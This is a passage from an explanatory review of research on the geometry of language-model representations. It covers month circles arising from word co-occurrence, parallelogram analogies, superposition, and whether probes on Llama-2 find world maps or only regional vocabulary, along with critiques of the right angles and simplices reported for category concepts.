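The months can form a circle even without the scores for pairs of months. Karkada and colleagues set all these scores to zero, as if months co-occurred only by chance, and left the rest of the table unchanged. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in order on a circle, and the dot products between months came close to the original scores.

The paper describes its experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment edited the co-occurrence table instead. Deleting the sentences would be a somewhat harder test, because it would also change how often each month occurs with other words, such as "snow".

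The circle remains because the embeddings are compressed. Embeddings with 25,000 dimensions could copy every entry of the table, including the zeros, but embeddings with 1,000 can keep only the strongest patterns. Time of year is a strong pattern because many words follow it. December and January both occur often with "ski" and rarely with "beach", which is enough to place them near each other.

Karkada and colleagues turn this into a model with a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity that influences what people write. Here the latent variable is the time of year, t. Each word i has its own peak season tᵢ, and its probability rises and falls around that peak:

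P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

If words occur independently of each other once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends only on the gap between the two peaks. The symmetry that the researchers first assumed now follows from the latent variable. It also extends to every seasonal word. The large eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of such words, whereas the months take up only 144 entries. In a table of 1,000 seasonal words, that is 144 out of a million, too few to disturb the leading eigenvectors much.

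To test this, the researchers built small tables from the twelve months and some helper words, again with the scores between months erased. Ten highly seasonal helpers were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Adding more helpers improved the reconstruction, and seasonal words improved it faster than random ones. However, the researchers identified the seasonal words by comparing them with the month embeddings, using the known order of the months. The test therefore shows that such words carry enough information to rebuild the circle, but not that an algorithm would find the circle without any month-to-month data.

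### Parallelograms from independent attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, had already explained parallelograms in a similar way. In their model, each word is a list of binary attributes, such as female or male and royal or not, written as +1 or −1. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest version, having the same value for attribute k multiplies the chance that two words co-occur by 1 + sₖ, and having different values multiplies it by 1 − sₖ.

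Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. If aₖ(i) is the value of attribute k for word i, the logarithm of the ratio to chance is

constant + Σ γₖ aₖ(i) aₖ(j), where γₖ = ½ log[(1 + sₖ) / (1 − sₖ)]

If each word has one coordinate per attribute, equal to √γₖ × aₖ, the dot product of two word vectors equals this sum apart from the constant. With s = 0.6 for gender and 0.8 for royalty, "man" is at (−0.83, −1.05), "woman" at (0.83, −1.05), "king" at (−0.83, 1.05) and "queen" at (0.83, 1.05). The step from "man" to "woman" is the same as from "king" to "queen", so the analogy holds exactly.

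Without the logarithm, the analogy can fail. Multiplying out the original product creates an additional coordinate for gender times royalty, which is positive for "queen" and "man" and negative for "king" and "woman". If the coordinate has size 1 for each word, king − man + woman gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, but "queen" is at +1. Embeddings with few dimensions may omit this coordinate, while those with more dimensions include it. Korchinski and colleagues compared tables with and without the logarithm on Wikipedia, using the analogy questions of Mikolov and colleagues. With the logarithm, accuracy was higher and levelled off as dimensions increased.

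Their model also explains why, in earlier research, analogies still worked after researchers had removed every sentence containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen". The parallelograms, like the circle of months, depend on many words at once. With d attributes there are 2^d possible words, and the important eigenvalues are of order 2^d, while erasing all the pairs for one attribute changes the table by only about 2^(d/2). For eight attributes, that is a change of roughly 16, compared with eigenvalues of roughly 256. When Korchinski and colleagues erased the matching pairs from their Wikipedia table, accuracy fell only slightly.

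Real vocabularies don't contain a word for every combination of attributes. In simulations with twelve attributes, the researchers kept a random 15% of the words and added noise, and the analogies still worked well. The assumption that attributes act independently is harder to relax. "Bank" has several meanings that appear alongside different words, and some attributes apply only within a category, as breed applies to dogs. The researchers leave both cases to future work. Karkada and colleagues show that a table can combine seasons with independent attributes, and that the circle and the parallelograms then occupy perpendicular parts of the space.

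### Useful interference

Word embeddings fit pairs of words. Prieto and colleagues looked for the same shapes in a network that has to reconstruct whole lists of words, closer to the setting in which researchers first studied superposition. They split a Wikipedia-based collection into passages and recorded which of 10,000 common words each contained. A network then had to squeeze each list into a smaller number of dimensions and rebuild it. Its estimate for word i is

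ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where f is 1 for a word in the passage and 0 otherwise, the sum covers all the other words, b is a constant that the network learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

Interference between words, which the usual account of superposition treats as noise, can be useful when words tend to occur together. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions in the network, the presence of "December" helps it reconstruct "Christmas". Prieto and colleagues found that the surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the held-out passages that contained it. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle that matched the one in the word counts.

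The circle depended on how much the network had to compress. With more dimensions, the months' directions became perpendicular and the circle disappeared, but the first ten Roman numerals still kept an ordered arrangement. Penalizing large weights during training, a common practice for language models, favoured solutions that use the correlations. The same text can therefore produce different shapes in networks of different sizes. A real transformer has many layers and a different task, so these experiments don't show how compressed its activations are.

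Prieto and colleagues also found maps and circles that don't come from co-occurrence. They trained a small network to give the compass direction between two of the 1,000 largest US cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated in the input. A linear probe still recovered the positions of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions that encoded the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions. A network trained on addition that wraps around, as on a clock, gave similar results with circles.

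The geography still came from the training data, because the correct answers depend on where the cities are. But the network learned it from the task, and a table of which cities occur together would not have contained a map. A map in a language model's activations could come from either word co-occurrence or the task the model was trained on.

### Chords and stars

Shifting every month by the same number of places is one kind of symmetry. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, from October 2026, extends the theory to many others. In mathematics, a group is a set of moves that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a sphere. If applying the same move to two words never changes their score, the group determines what kinds of patterns the eigenvectors can contain, and the text determines only how strong each pattern is. For the months, the patterns are the sines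 and cosines from the earlier proof.

The researchers used musical chords to test a more complicated symmetry. They counted how often pairs of the 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords) occur near each other in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposing a chord moves every note the same distance, and inverting it swaps major and minor. A table whose scores stay the same when both chords in a pair are transposed or inverted accounted for 82% of the variation in the real table, and none of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords came close. The theory predicts from this symmetry that the chords form two interleaved rings, one of major chords and one of minor. The predicted positions had an average cosine of 0.98 with the actual embeddings. The strongest ring was the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of keys in music theory. A small transformer trained on chord sequences had the same structure,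 with a cosine of 0.91.

For points on a sphere, the theory predicts patterns called spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a globe. The three that vary most slowly are the x, y and z coordinates, so plotting them gives a sphere. The next five vary twice as fast and should appear as weaker components. The researchers looked for both in activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had collected for 188 stars and constellations. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the sphere matched the true positions in the sky with a cosine of 0.92, against 0.12 for shuffled objects. The faster patterns reached 0.73, against 0.17. Five of the seven models tested had the patterns in the predicted order.

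These results show that the activations depend on the angle between two objects in the sky, but not that this dependence came from word counts, because the researchers used the activations in place of a co-occurrence table. The evidence from text is weaker. The 17 million words of Wikipedia showed no link between co-occurrence and position in the sky. Four of 24 astronomy books did, and the researchers used only those four, which made some resemblance likely from the start. Embeddings from these books gave a cosine of 0.55 for the sphere, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would match the language model. The researchers consider it plausible that the model read that much, but it could also have learned positions from published coordinates.

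### From word embeddings to transformers

All these proofs concern one fixed vector per word, or a small network that compresses word lists, whereas a transformer computes its activations from context. For example, Gemma 2 2B places "May" off the circle of months at every layer when given the word alone, but moves it towards the circle from one layer to the next when given a prompt about months of the year. Karkada and colleagues say that their theory doesn't cover this. It also doesn't explain why Tiblias and colleagues found dates on a circle when the question was about order and in clusters when it was about seasons, since the word counts are the same in both cases.

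Part of the argument for extending the theory to transformers is that, in studies cited by Karkada and colleagues, language models learned simple correlations between tokens before more complex ones. Later learning might then build on an arrangement that the pair counts had already set. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses next-token training directly, in a simplified setting, and also finds that concepts emerge as principal components of the statistics of the training data.

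### The training objective as a rival source

Other researchers attribute linear structure to how models learn. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) argues that a contrastive objective, which pulls the vectors of related words together and pushes others apart, is enough to make the steps in an analogy parallel. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) make a related argument about next-token prediction in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*.

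In their model, a text settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word could be "king" or "queen". They first prove a result close to the statistical account. If the odds of a concept are the same in every context that leaves it open, the steps between the words in matching pairs are parallel, except in a part of the space that the proof doesn't constrain.

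Their main argument concerns contexts that settle the concept. Let Δ be the step from "king" to "queen" in the vectors that the model uses to score the next word, and let w₁ and w₀ be the activations for a context that requires a female word and one that requires a male word. The model gives the wrong word a probability of e^(−Δ·w₁) times that of the right word in one context, and e^(Δ·w₀) times in the other. Both should be zero, so training in effect tries to minimise

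e^(−Δ·w₁) + e^(Δ·w₀)

No finite Δ achieves zero, and gradient descent, the usual training method, keeps making Δ longer. But the direction of Δ converges to the one that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends only on w₁ and w₀, so the step from "man" to "woman" converges to the same direction.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated data from three to seven concepts with randomly chosen dependencies and probabilities. After training, steps for the same concept had an average cosine of at least 0.97. Because the dependencies were random, the parallel steps didn't require any particular pattern of correlation between concepts, but they did require data in which contexts rule out words. This is also a property of text, so the two explanations overlap.

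Gradient descent may also help determine the angles between concepts, which, as Park and colleagues point out, next-token probabilities alone leave undetermined. Jiang and colleagues argue that training tends to line up the activations with the vectors for the next word, which makes unrelated concepts nearly perpendicular. In Llama-2, steps for different concepts were close to perpendicular. The step from French to Spanish texts also lined up best with the steps between French or Spanish words and their counterparts, but the alignment was much weaker than in the simulations.

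The proof uses a heavily simplified transformer in which each combination of concepts corresponds to exactly one token, and each context has a vector that training can adjust freely. A real transformer has to compute that vector from the words. The theory also covers only yes-or-no concepts, so it can explain parallel steps but not the circle of months or the curve of years.

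## Whether probes find a map or regional vocabulary

Writers mention places in the same region alongside the same languages, currencies, politicians and weather. A probe might therefore predict a place's latitude from activations that contain only these associations, not a map. Static word embeddings offer a way to test this because they contain only word associations. If a probe can predict coordinates from them, its success doesn't depend on anything a language model computes about the place.

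Researchers recovered maps from word statistics long before they probed Llama-2. *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) measured how similarly newspapers write about 50 large US cities and placed similar cities close together on a plane. The positions correlated with true longitude at 0.29 to 0.61 and with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44, depending on the newspaper, though the method could not distinguish north from south. *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015) fitted a formula to the word2vec vectors of 1,645 cities. For held-out cities, distances between the predicted positions correlated with true distances at 0.88. *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* (Gatti, Marelli and colleagues, 2022) compared the vectors of 25 European capitals with those for "north", "south", "east" and "west", without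 fitting anything. True position accounted for 24% of the variation in the north-south scores and 10% in the east-west scores. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared word2vec with early transformers on 3,527 cities. With a linear probe, only the larger version of BERT beat word2vec, and average errors ranged from about 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres.

Gurnee and Tegmark objected that earlier embedding studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations, though this describes the results of Gupta and colleagues poorly. They also pointed out that the largest model Liétard and colleagues tested had only 345 million parameters. But they didn't test static embeddings on their own lists, which were much longer.

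### Static vectors on the original lists

Barenholtz made that comparison for the world places and the historical figures, using three sets of 300-dimensional static embeddings (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText). To represent a name, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of its words, regardless of order, so the vector for "Dallas County" is halfway between those for "Dallas" and "County". The probe was the same kind of ridge regression, with the same train-test split. Barenholtz excluded names with no words in an embedding's vocabulary, which left 85–92% of the places and 97–98% of the figures.

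For coordinates, R² was 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText. For year of death, it was 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57, respectively. The Llama-2 models reached 0.88 to 0.91 on coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 on year of death. Fixed word associations therefore account for about half the variation in both properties, and the language models account for considerably more.

To see what a probe might be picking up, Barenholtz looked for common words whose GloVe vectors were most similar to those of place names in one part of the world. Places farther east were closer to British spellings, such as "learnt" and "organising". Places farther west were closer to words linked to American universities and cities, such as "purdue" and "anaheim", and places farther south were closer to "mozambican" and "dengue". Similarity to some words correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although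 none of the words refers to a coordinate. These words are the extremes from a list of almost 16,000, so they only illustrate the signal.

The signal must be spread across much of the vocabulary, because most of it survives without the directions that country names span. When Barenholtz removed those directions, R² for latitude fell by 0.095 from 0.47. Removing directions for matched random words lowered it by 0.032.

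A parallel test on emotions shows that banning telltale words doesn't remove this kind of signal either. Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories whose writer was forbidden to name the emotion or use a synonym. One story about desperation describes a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. It never contains "desperate", but many of its words often appear near "desperate" in other texts. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used similar ones written by another model. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. In a similar test on sentences about pain, however, the static vectors were weak at separating pain from intense positive experiences, while language models separated them clearly.

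### How a list of countries can earn a high R²

Llama-2's lead of about 0.3 in R² could come from a finer map or from more accurate information about which country each place is in. R² is a poor way to tell these apart. The table below compares two hypothetical probes on six held-out cities. The country-only probe predicts each city's latitude as the average for its country's places in the fitting data. The shifted probe gets the order and spacing of the cities within each country exactly right, but puts every country 10 degrees too far north or south.

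| City | True latitude | Country-only probe | Shifted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 59 | 58 | 49 |
| Malmö | 56 | 58 | 46 |
| Milan | 45 | 43 | 55 |
| Naples | 41 | 43 | 51 |
| Brasília | −16 | −18 | −6 |
| Rio de Janeiro | −23 | −18 | −13 |

The squared errors add up to 42 for the country-only probe and 600 for the shifted probe. Guessing the mean latitude of 27 each time would give 6,734. R² is therefore 0.99 for the country-only probe and 0.91 for the shifted one. The country-only probe scores higher even though it can't tell Stockholm from Malmö, because latitude differs much more between these countries than within them.

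The real lists are just as lopsided. Differences between countries make up 96% of the variation in latitude and 97% of that in longitude. This is why Barenholtz's oracle, which is given only the true country, outscores every Llama-2 model. For the historical figures, differences between centuries make up 99.6% of the variation, so an oracle given only the century has an R² that rounds to 1.00.

To measure what a map would add to knowing the country, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated the remainders. The shifted probe scores 1, and the country-only probe scores 0 because its predictions are the same throughout each country. The same calculation works for continents and centuries.

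| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Latitude order within continents | Latitude order within countries | R², year of death | Order within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0 | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, average of starting vectors | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
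| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Country or century oracle | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.92 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Llama-2-7B orders places within continents far better than GloVe does, but the oracle, which uses only each place's country, does better still, so country information alone could explain Llama-2-7B's lead over GloVe. Within countries, the correlation for Llama-2-7B is only 0.35. When Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for its true country, which erases all order within countries, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the differences the model predicted within countries added more error than information. Doing the same with centuries raised R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94.

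Barenholtz concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in coarse sorting, which richer word associations should also improve. The results within countries can be read more favourably to the models, because GloVe and Word2Vec have almost no order at that level, whereas Llama-2-7B has some. A probe refitted after country membership was removed found more order.

### What the layers add

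Layer 0 in the table is the starting vector of a name's last token, before attention has brought in the rest of the name. This token is often only a fragment; Pythia's tokenizer, for example, splits 97% of the names into two or more tokens. Even so, a probe on this vector predicts coordinates about as well as one on static embeddings, perhaps because endings such as "-shire" and "-grad" suggest a region. Gurnee and Tegmark started at layer 1, so their results didn't show how much location information was available before any processing.

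Later layers combine the tokens of a name, but this explains only part of the rise in accuracy. When Barenholtz averaged the starting vectors of all the tokens in each name, R² rose only to 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, well short of the 0.88 in the later layers. The number of dimensions doesn't explain the gain either, because Llama-2-7B still scored 0.86 and 0.87 when Barenholtz cut its activations to 300 principal components. Most of the gain therefore comes from what the layers compute, though they could be retrieving either a position or only a country.

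Barenholtz next measured how much of the information in the activations overlaps with the static vectors. He used linear regression to predict each activation from the name's static vector, then subtracted the prediction. This removed a third or less of the activations' variance, but the R² for predicting coordinates from Llama-2-7B's activations fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing random parts of the same size barely changed R².

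Some of this overlap must be country membership, which both kinds of vector encode. Barenholtz therefore repeated the subtraction on the activations with country membership removed, where a new probe had still found some order within countries. Subtracting whatever the static vectors could still predict lowered the probe's correlations from 0.55 to 0.46 for latitude and from 0.53 to 0.39 for longitude. A random removal of the same size left them at 0.54 and 0.52. A linear formula therefore can't recover most of Llama-2-7B's order within countries from the average of a name's word vectors. For historical figures, subtracting what the static vectors could predict lowered the correlation within centuries from 0.13 to 0.03.

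### Vectors for places instead of words

Averaged word vectors poorly capture what people write about a place. The vector for "Paris" mixes the French capital with the city in Texas, and the vector for "County" doesn't identify which county. Llama-2 might do better because it works out which place a name refers to, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec. Its vectors are also static, but each Wikipedia article has its own, which represents one particular place or person. Training adjusts an article's vector to predict the words around links to that article and the other articles it is linked with.

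These entity vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. On those items, the results were:

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Latitude order within countries | Median error for places | R², year of death | Median error for figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the name's words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
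| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B in R² on coordinates and come within 0.02 of Llama-2-7B on year of death, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. They also order places within countries slightly better than Pythia-2.8B by latitude, though not by longitude. This weakens the argument that ordering places within a country requires a map.

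The entity vectors and Pythia-2.8B have similar R², but Pythia-2.8B's median error is only half as large. R² uses squared errors, which give great weight to the worst misses, so Pythia-2.8B presumably places most names fairly well and a few on the wrong side of the world, while the entity vectors are moderately wrong about many. Llama-2-7B is clearly more accurate than both on places by either measure.

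Entity vectors also have advantages that a language model lacks. Each vector is already tied to the right place, whereas Llama-2 has to infer the place from its name. The vectors are trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place list. An article about a village typically links to its district and to neighbouring villages, so its vector can encode geographical relations that editors entered by hand. Barenholtz acknowledges the first two points and treats the entity vectors as an existence proof. They show that fixed associations are enough to produce most of the probe's accuracy, but not how Llama-2 produces it.

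The two explanations can also both be true. Karkada and colleagues showed for US states that co-occurrence can itself contain patterns that vary smoothly across a map. A language model could learn a real map from those patterns and then refine it. Barenholtz claims only that accurate decoding and success on held-out names can't establish that language models have internal models of the world, not that they lack them.

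This comparison also leaves out much of Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence. Barenholtz didn't test static embeddings on the US or New York lists, on artworks or headlines, or on a type of entity excluded from the probe's training data. The neurons and interventions have no counterpart in a static embedding. Llama-2-7B was the largest model in the comparison, and the 70-billion-parameter version might order places within countries much better.

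### Dates and places in commercial embedding models

Feuerstein and colleagues built their axes from a few pairs of examples, which leaves little room for memorization. Vocabulary is still a problem, because the difference between texts from two periods includes whatever changed between them, such as the subjects people wrote about.

Their comparison of two embedding models on US State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 illustrates the problem. They built a time axis from the three pairs of speeches furthest apart in date and ranked the speeches along it. To score a ranking, they used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order:

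| Speeches | voyage-lite-01 | OpenAI's ada-002 |
|---|---|---|
| All presidents | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Republican presidents | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Democratic presidents | 0.71 | 0.80 |

A τ of 0.79 means that about 90% of pairs were in the right order. The model from Voyage AI did better overall, but OpenAI's did better on Democratic presidents. This reversal may be noise, since there is only about one speech a year. It could also occur if each axis followed changes in what presidents talk about, since those changes may differ between the parties.

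Feuerstein and colleagues say that changes in topics, jargon and grammar could explain the time signal. The signal remained when they masked years, events and people's names in preliminary tests. But this masking leaves the rest of a period's vocabulary in place, much as the ban on emotion words did in the stories.

Feuerstein and colleagues also tested whether the models capture how longitude wraps around the globe. They split a list of cities into three stretches and ordered each one separately. The correlation with the true order was 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.70 from Budapest to Tokyo and 0.93 from Tokyo to Manhattan. The last stretch crosses the line where longitude jumps from 180° east to 180° west, so they suggest that the model may represent longitude as a circle. However, each text named both the city and the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so part of the order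 could come from the country names. They report no results for static embeddings on the same texts, so their correlations don't show how much a language model adds.

### Results that would favour a map

Barenholtz suggests testing places whose vocabulary suggests a different location from their real one. Réunion, for example, shares France's language, currency and institutions but lies in the Indian Ocean near Madagascar. Gupta and colleagues found errors of this kind with static embeddings. Their formula put French Polynesia and Nauru, which are in the Pacific, in the Indian Ocean near better-known islands such as the Seychelles, and moved Central American countries towards South America. If such places could be located correctly from a language model's activations but not from static word and entity vectors, regional vocabulary would be a less convincing explanation. It would still be possible,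 though, because a language model learns from far more text and might have picked up better associations.

Hiding whole regions from the probe makes the test harder to pass with associations alone, because the probe cannot learn where the hidden region's vocabulary belongs. The evidence for a map would be clear if a probe accurately located places on a continent it had never seen when using a language model, but failed when using static vectors. So far, both have failed. With each continent hidden in turn, R² for latitude and longitude was −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, −0.03 and −0.68 for the entity vectors, and −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2-7B. When the Americas were hidden, the median error in longitude was more than 140 degrees for GloVe, Word2Vec and both language models, which is roughly the error one would expect from a probe that put every American place at the average longitude of the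 other continents.

The timeline results come closer to supporting a map. When blocks of death years were held out of the probe's training, R² was negative for GloVe (−0.11), Word2Vec (−0.16) and the entity vectors (−0.27), but positive for Pythia-2.8B (0.11) and Llama-2-7B (0.19). The language models therefore contain some information about dates that transfers to unseen periods better than fixed associations do, but the predicted dates are still imprecise. For Llama-2-7B, the median error was 97 to 133 years in the three middle blocks, where the probe was trained on people from both before and after, and rose to 509 years in the earliest block and 337 in the latest.

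## Whether the pattern comes from the model or from the analysis

Critics who attribute the map to regional vocabulary accept that the activations contain the information a probe found. A more basic objection is that the method would have produced the same pattern from almost any data. Researchers have raised this objection to the right angles Park and colleagues reported between categories of words, and to shapes found in the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

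### The causal inner product

Next-word probabilities don't determine the angles between concepts, so Park and colleagues look for a replacement for the dot product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. They call such concepts causally separable and the replacement a causal inner product. Language and gender are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not causally separable, because one word can't undergo both.

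Building such a measure from examples would take the directions of as many concepts as the space has dimensions. Park and colleagues instead assume that if someone picks a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French says almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads them to the formula

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next word. Using this formula amounts to rescaling the space until the output vectors vary equally in every direction, and then measuring angles as usual. Suppose the output vectors have a standard deviation of 3 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation. The directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) are 37 degrees apart. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

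In a space of d dimensions, the definition of the measure leaves d numbers free. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so. Other values would keep causally separable concepts perpendicular but change other angles. The measure is useful in practice because, under it, the direction that separates "king" from "queen" among the output words is also the direction to add to an activation to make the next word female. But the definition requires language and gender to be perpendicular, so finding that they are checks the formula and doesn't show that they are perpendicular in the model itself.

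### Right angles and polytopes for categories

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) later extended the theory from concepts with two opposite values, such as gender, to properties with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal". It represents "is an animal" by a vector whose length matters as well as its direction. After the rescaling, every animal word should extend about the same distance along this vector, and every other word about zero.

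Mammals are a kind of animal, so moving from "animal" to "mammal" shouldn't change whether a word refers to an animal. The theory predicts that the step between the two vectors is perpendicular to the animal vector. In two dimensions, "animal" might be (2, 0) and "mammal" (2, 1.5). The step between them is (0, 1.5), which is perpendicular to (2, 0). The claim concerns only such steps down a hierarchy, since the "animal" and "mammal" vectors themselves are just 37 degrees apart.

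Park and colleagues represent a category such as "kind of animal" by a polytope, a flat-sided shape with the vectors of the category's members at its corners. They proved that if the probabilities of the members can vary freely enough, the polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. To test the theory, they took 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, and estimated their vectors in Google's Gemma. The conference version of the paper also covers Llama 3.

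### Nonsense categories

In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, critics ran the group's published code on two new lists. One grouped emotion words under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The other had five groups of about a hundred unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". The nonsense groups produced the same right angles and simplices as the animals. A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, concludes that the results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". The critics also replaced Gemma's output vectors with random ones, and the animal categories still formed the same patterns.

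Part of the explanation is that random directions in many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Take two random vectors of length 1 in n dimensions. Their cosine is the sum

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ

The squared coordinates of each vector add up to 1, so each averages 1/n. Every product in the sum is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages 0. Its variance is therefore the average of its square, which is 1/n × 1/n = 1/n². The products are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum, the cosine, is n × 1/n² = 1/n, and its standard deviation is 1/√n.

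| Dimensions | Typical cosine | Typical deviation from a right angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 100 | 0.10 | 6° |
| 2,048 (the Gemma model tested) | 0.022 | 1.3° |

In 2,048 dimensions, fewer than one random pair in a million would have a cosine beyond 0.11 in either direction.

This calculation explains right angles between unrelated groups but not between a group's vector and the step from it to a subgroup's vector. If the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" were random and equally long, the step between them would make an angle of about 135 degrees with the animal vector, because the step is the mammal vector minus the animal vector. The right angle comes from the rescaling and from the subgroup's words also belonging to the larger group.

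Suppose the rescaling makes the vectors for "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus" exactly perpendicular, each along its own axis. If a group's vector is the average of its words' vectors, the vector for all four words is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the vector for "toaster" and "penguin" is (½, ½, 0, 0). The difference between them, (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), is perpendicular to the four-word vector because their dot product is zero. The same happens for any group and any part of it, however arbitrary. Gemma has far more words than dimensions, so the rescaling can make the word vectors only approximately perpendicular, and the resulting right angles are approximate too.

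The simplices need even less explanation. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and five random points in 2,048 dimensions almost always form a simplex.

The emotion list is weaker evidence against Park and colleagues. The critics expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions and objected that the method made them perpendicular. But a word for joy doesn't have the property "sadness", so by Park and colleagues' definition its component along the sadness vector should be about zero. The nonsense groups are stronger evidence because their members share no property for the model to represent.

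Park and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply, but their paper includes controls relevant to the objection. According to *Paper Review* (2025), a summary on a reader's personal blog, they fitted vectors on some of a concept's words and tested them on others. Held-out words with the property extended about as far along the vector as the theory predicts, and words without it extended about zero. This pattern disappeared when they shuffled the vectors among the words. The blog also says that the right angles remained after a control for high dimension.

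A group of unrelated words should fail the test on held-out words, because the positions of "toaster" and "penguin" don't help locate "cactus". The critique therefore removes most of the value of the angles and simplices as evidence, but it doesn't undermine the finding that animal words share a direction in Gemma.

### Hierarchies without the rescaling

Other researchers have since looked for hierarchies by methods that don't depend on the causal inner product. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses ordinary principal components and predicts their order from word counts. A made-up table for four animals shows how this works:

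| | Dog | Cat | Eagle | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cat | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Eagle | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sparrow | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates mammals from birds, has an eigenvalue of 1.2. The patterns that separate dog from cat and eagle from sparrow each have an eigenvalue of 0.4. The leading component therefore makes the coarse division, and later components make the finer ones.

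The researchers tested this prediction on symmetrical branches of WordNet. Successive components divided the branches from coarse to fine, both in static word embeddings and in language models' activations. Principal components are perpendicular by definition, so the right angles are again not a discovery. But the components didn't have to line up with the levels of the hierarchy, and they did. The researchers conclude that hierarchical geometry is real but doesn't require exactly perpendicular concept directions.

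Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked in the middle layers of two Llama and two Qwen models. Park and colleagues' method handles only output vectors for single tokens, so it can't place "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". Sakata and colleagues used prompts such as "Osaka is part of" and approximated the model's computation from child to parent by a linear formula:

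parent ≈ W × child + b

They fitted a separate formula for each level of the hierarchy in each of five domains: places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. Running the formula backwards from the activation for "Japan" gives a vector for "part of Japan", which they compared with the activations of cities. They fitted the formulas for places on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

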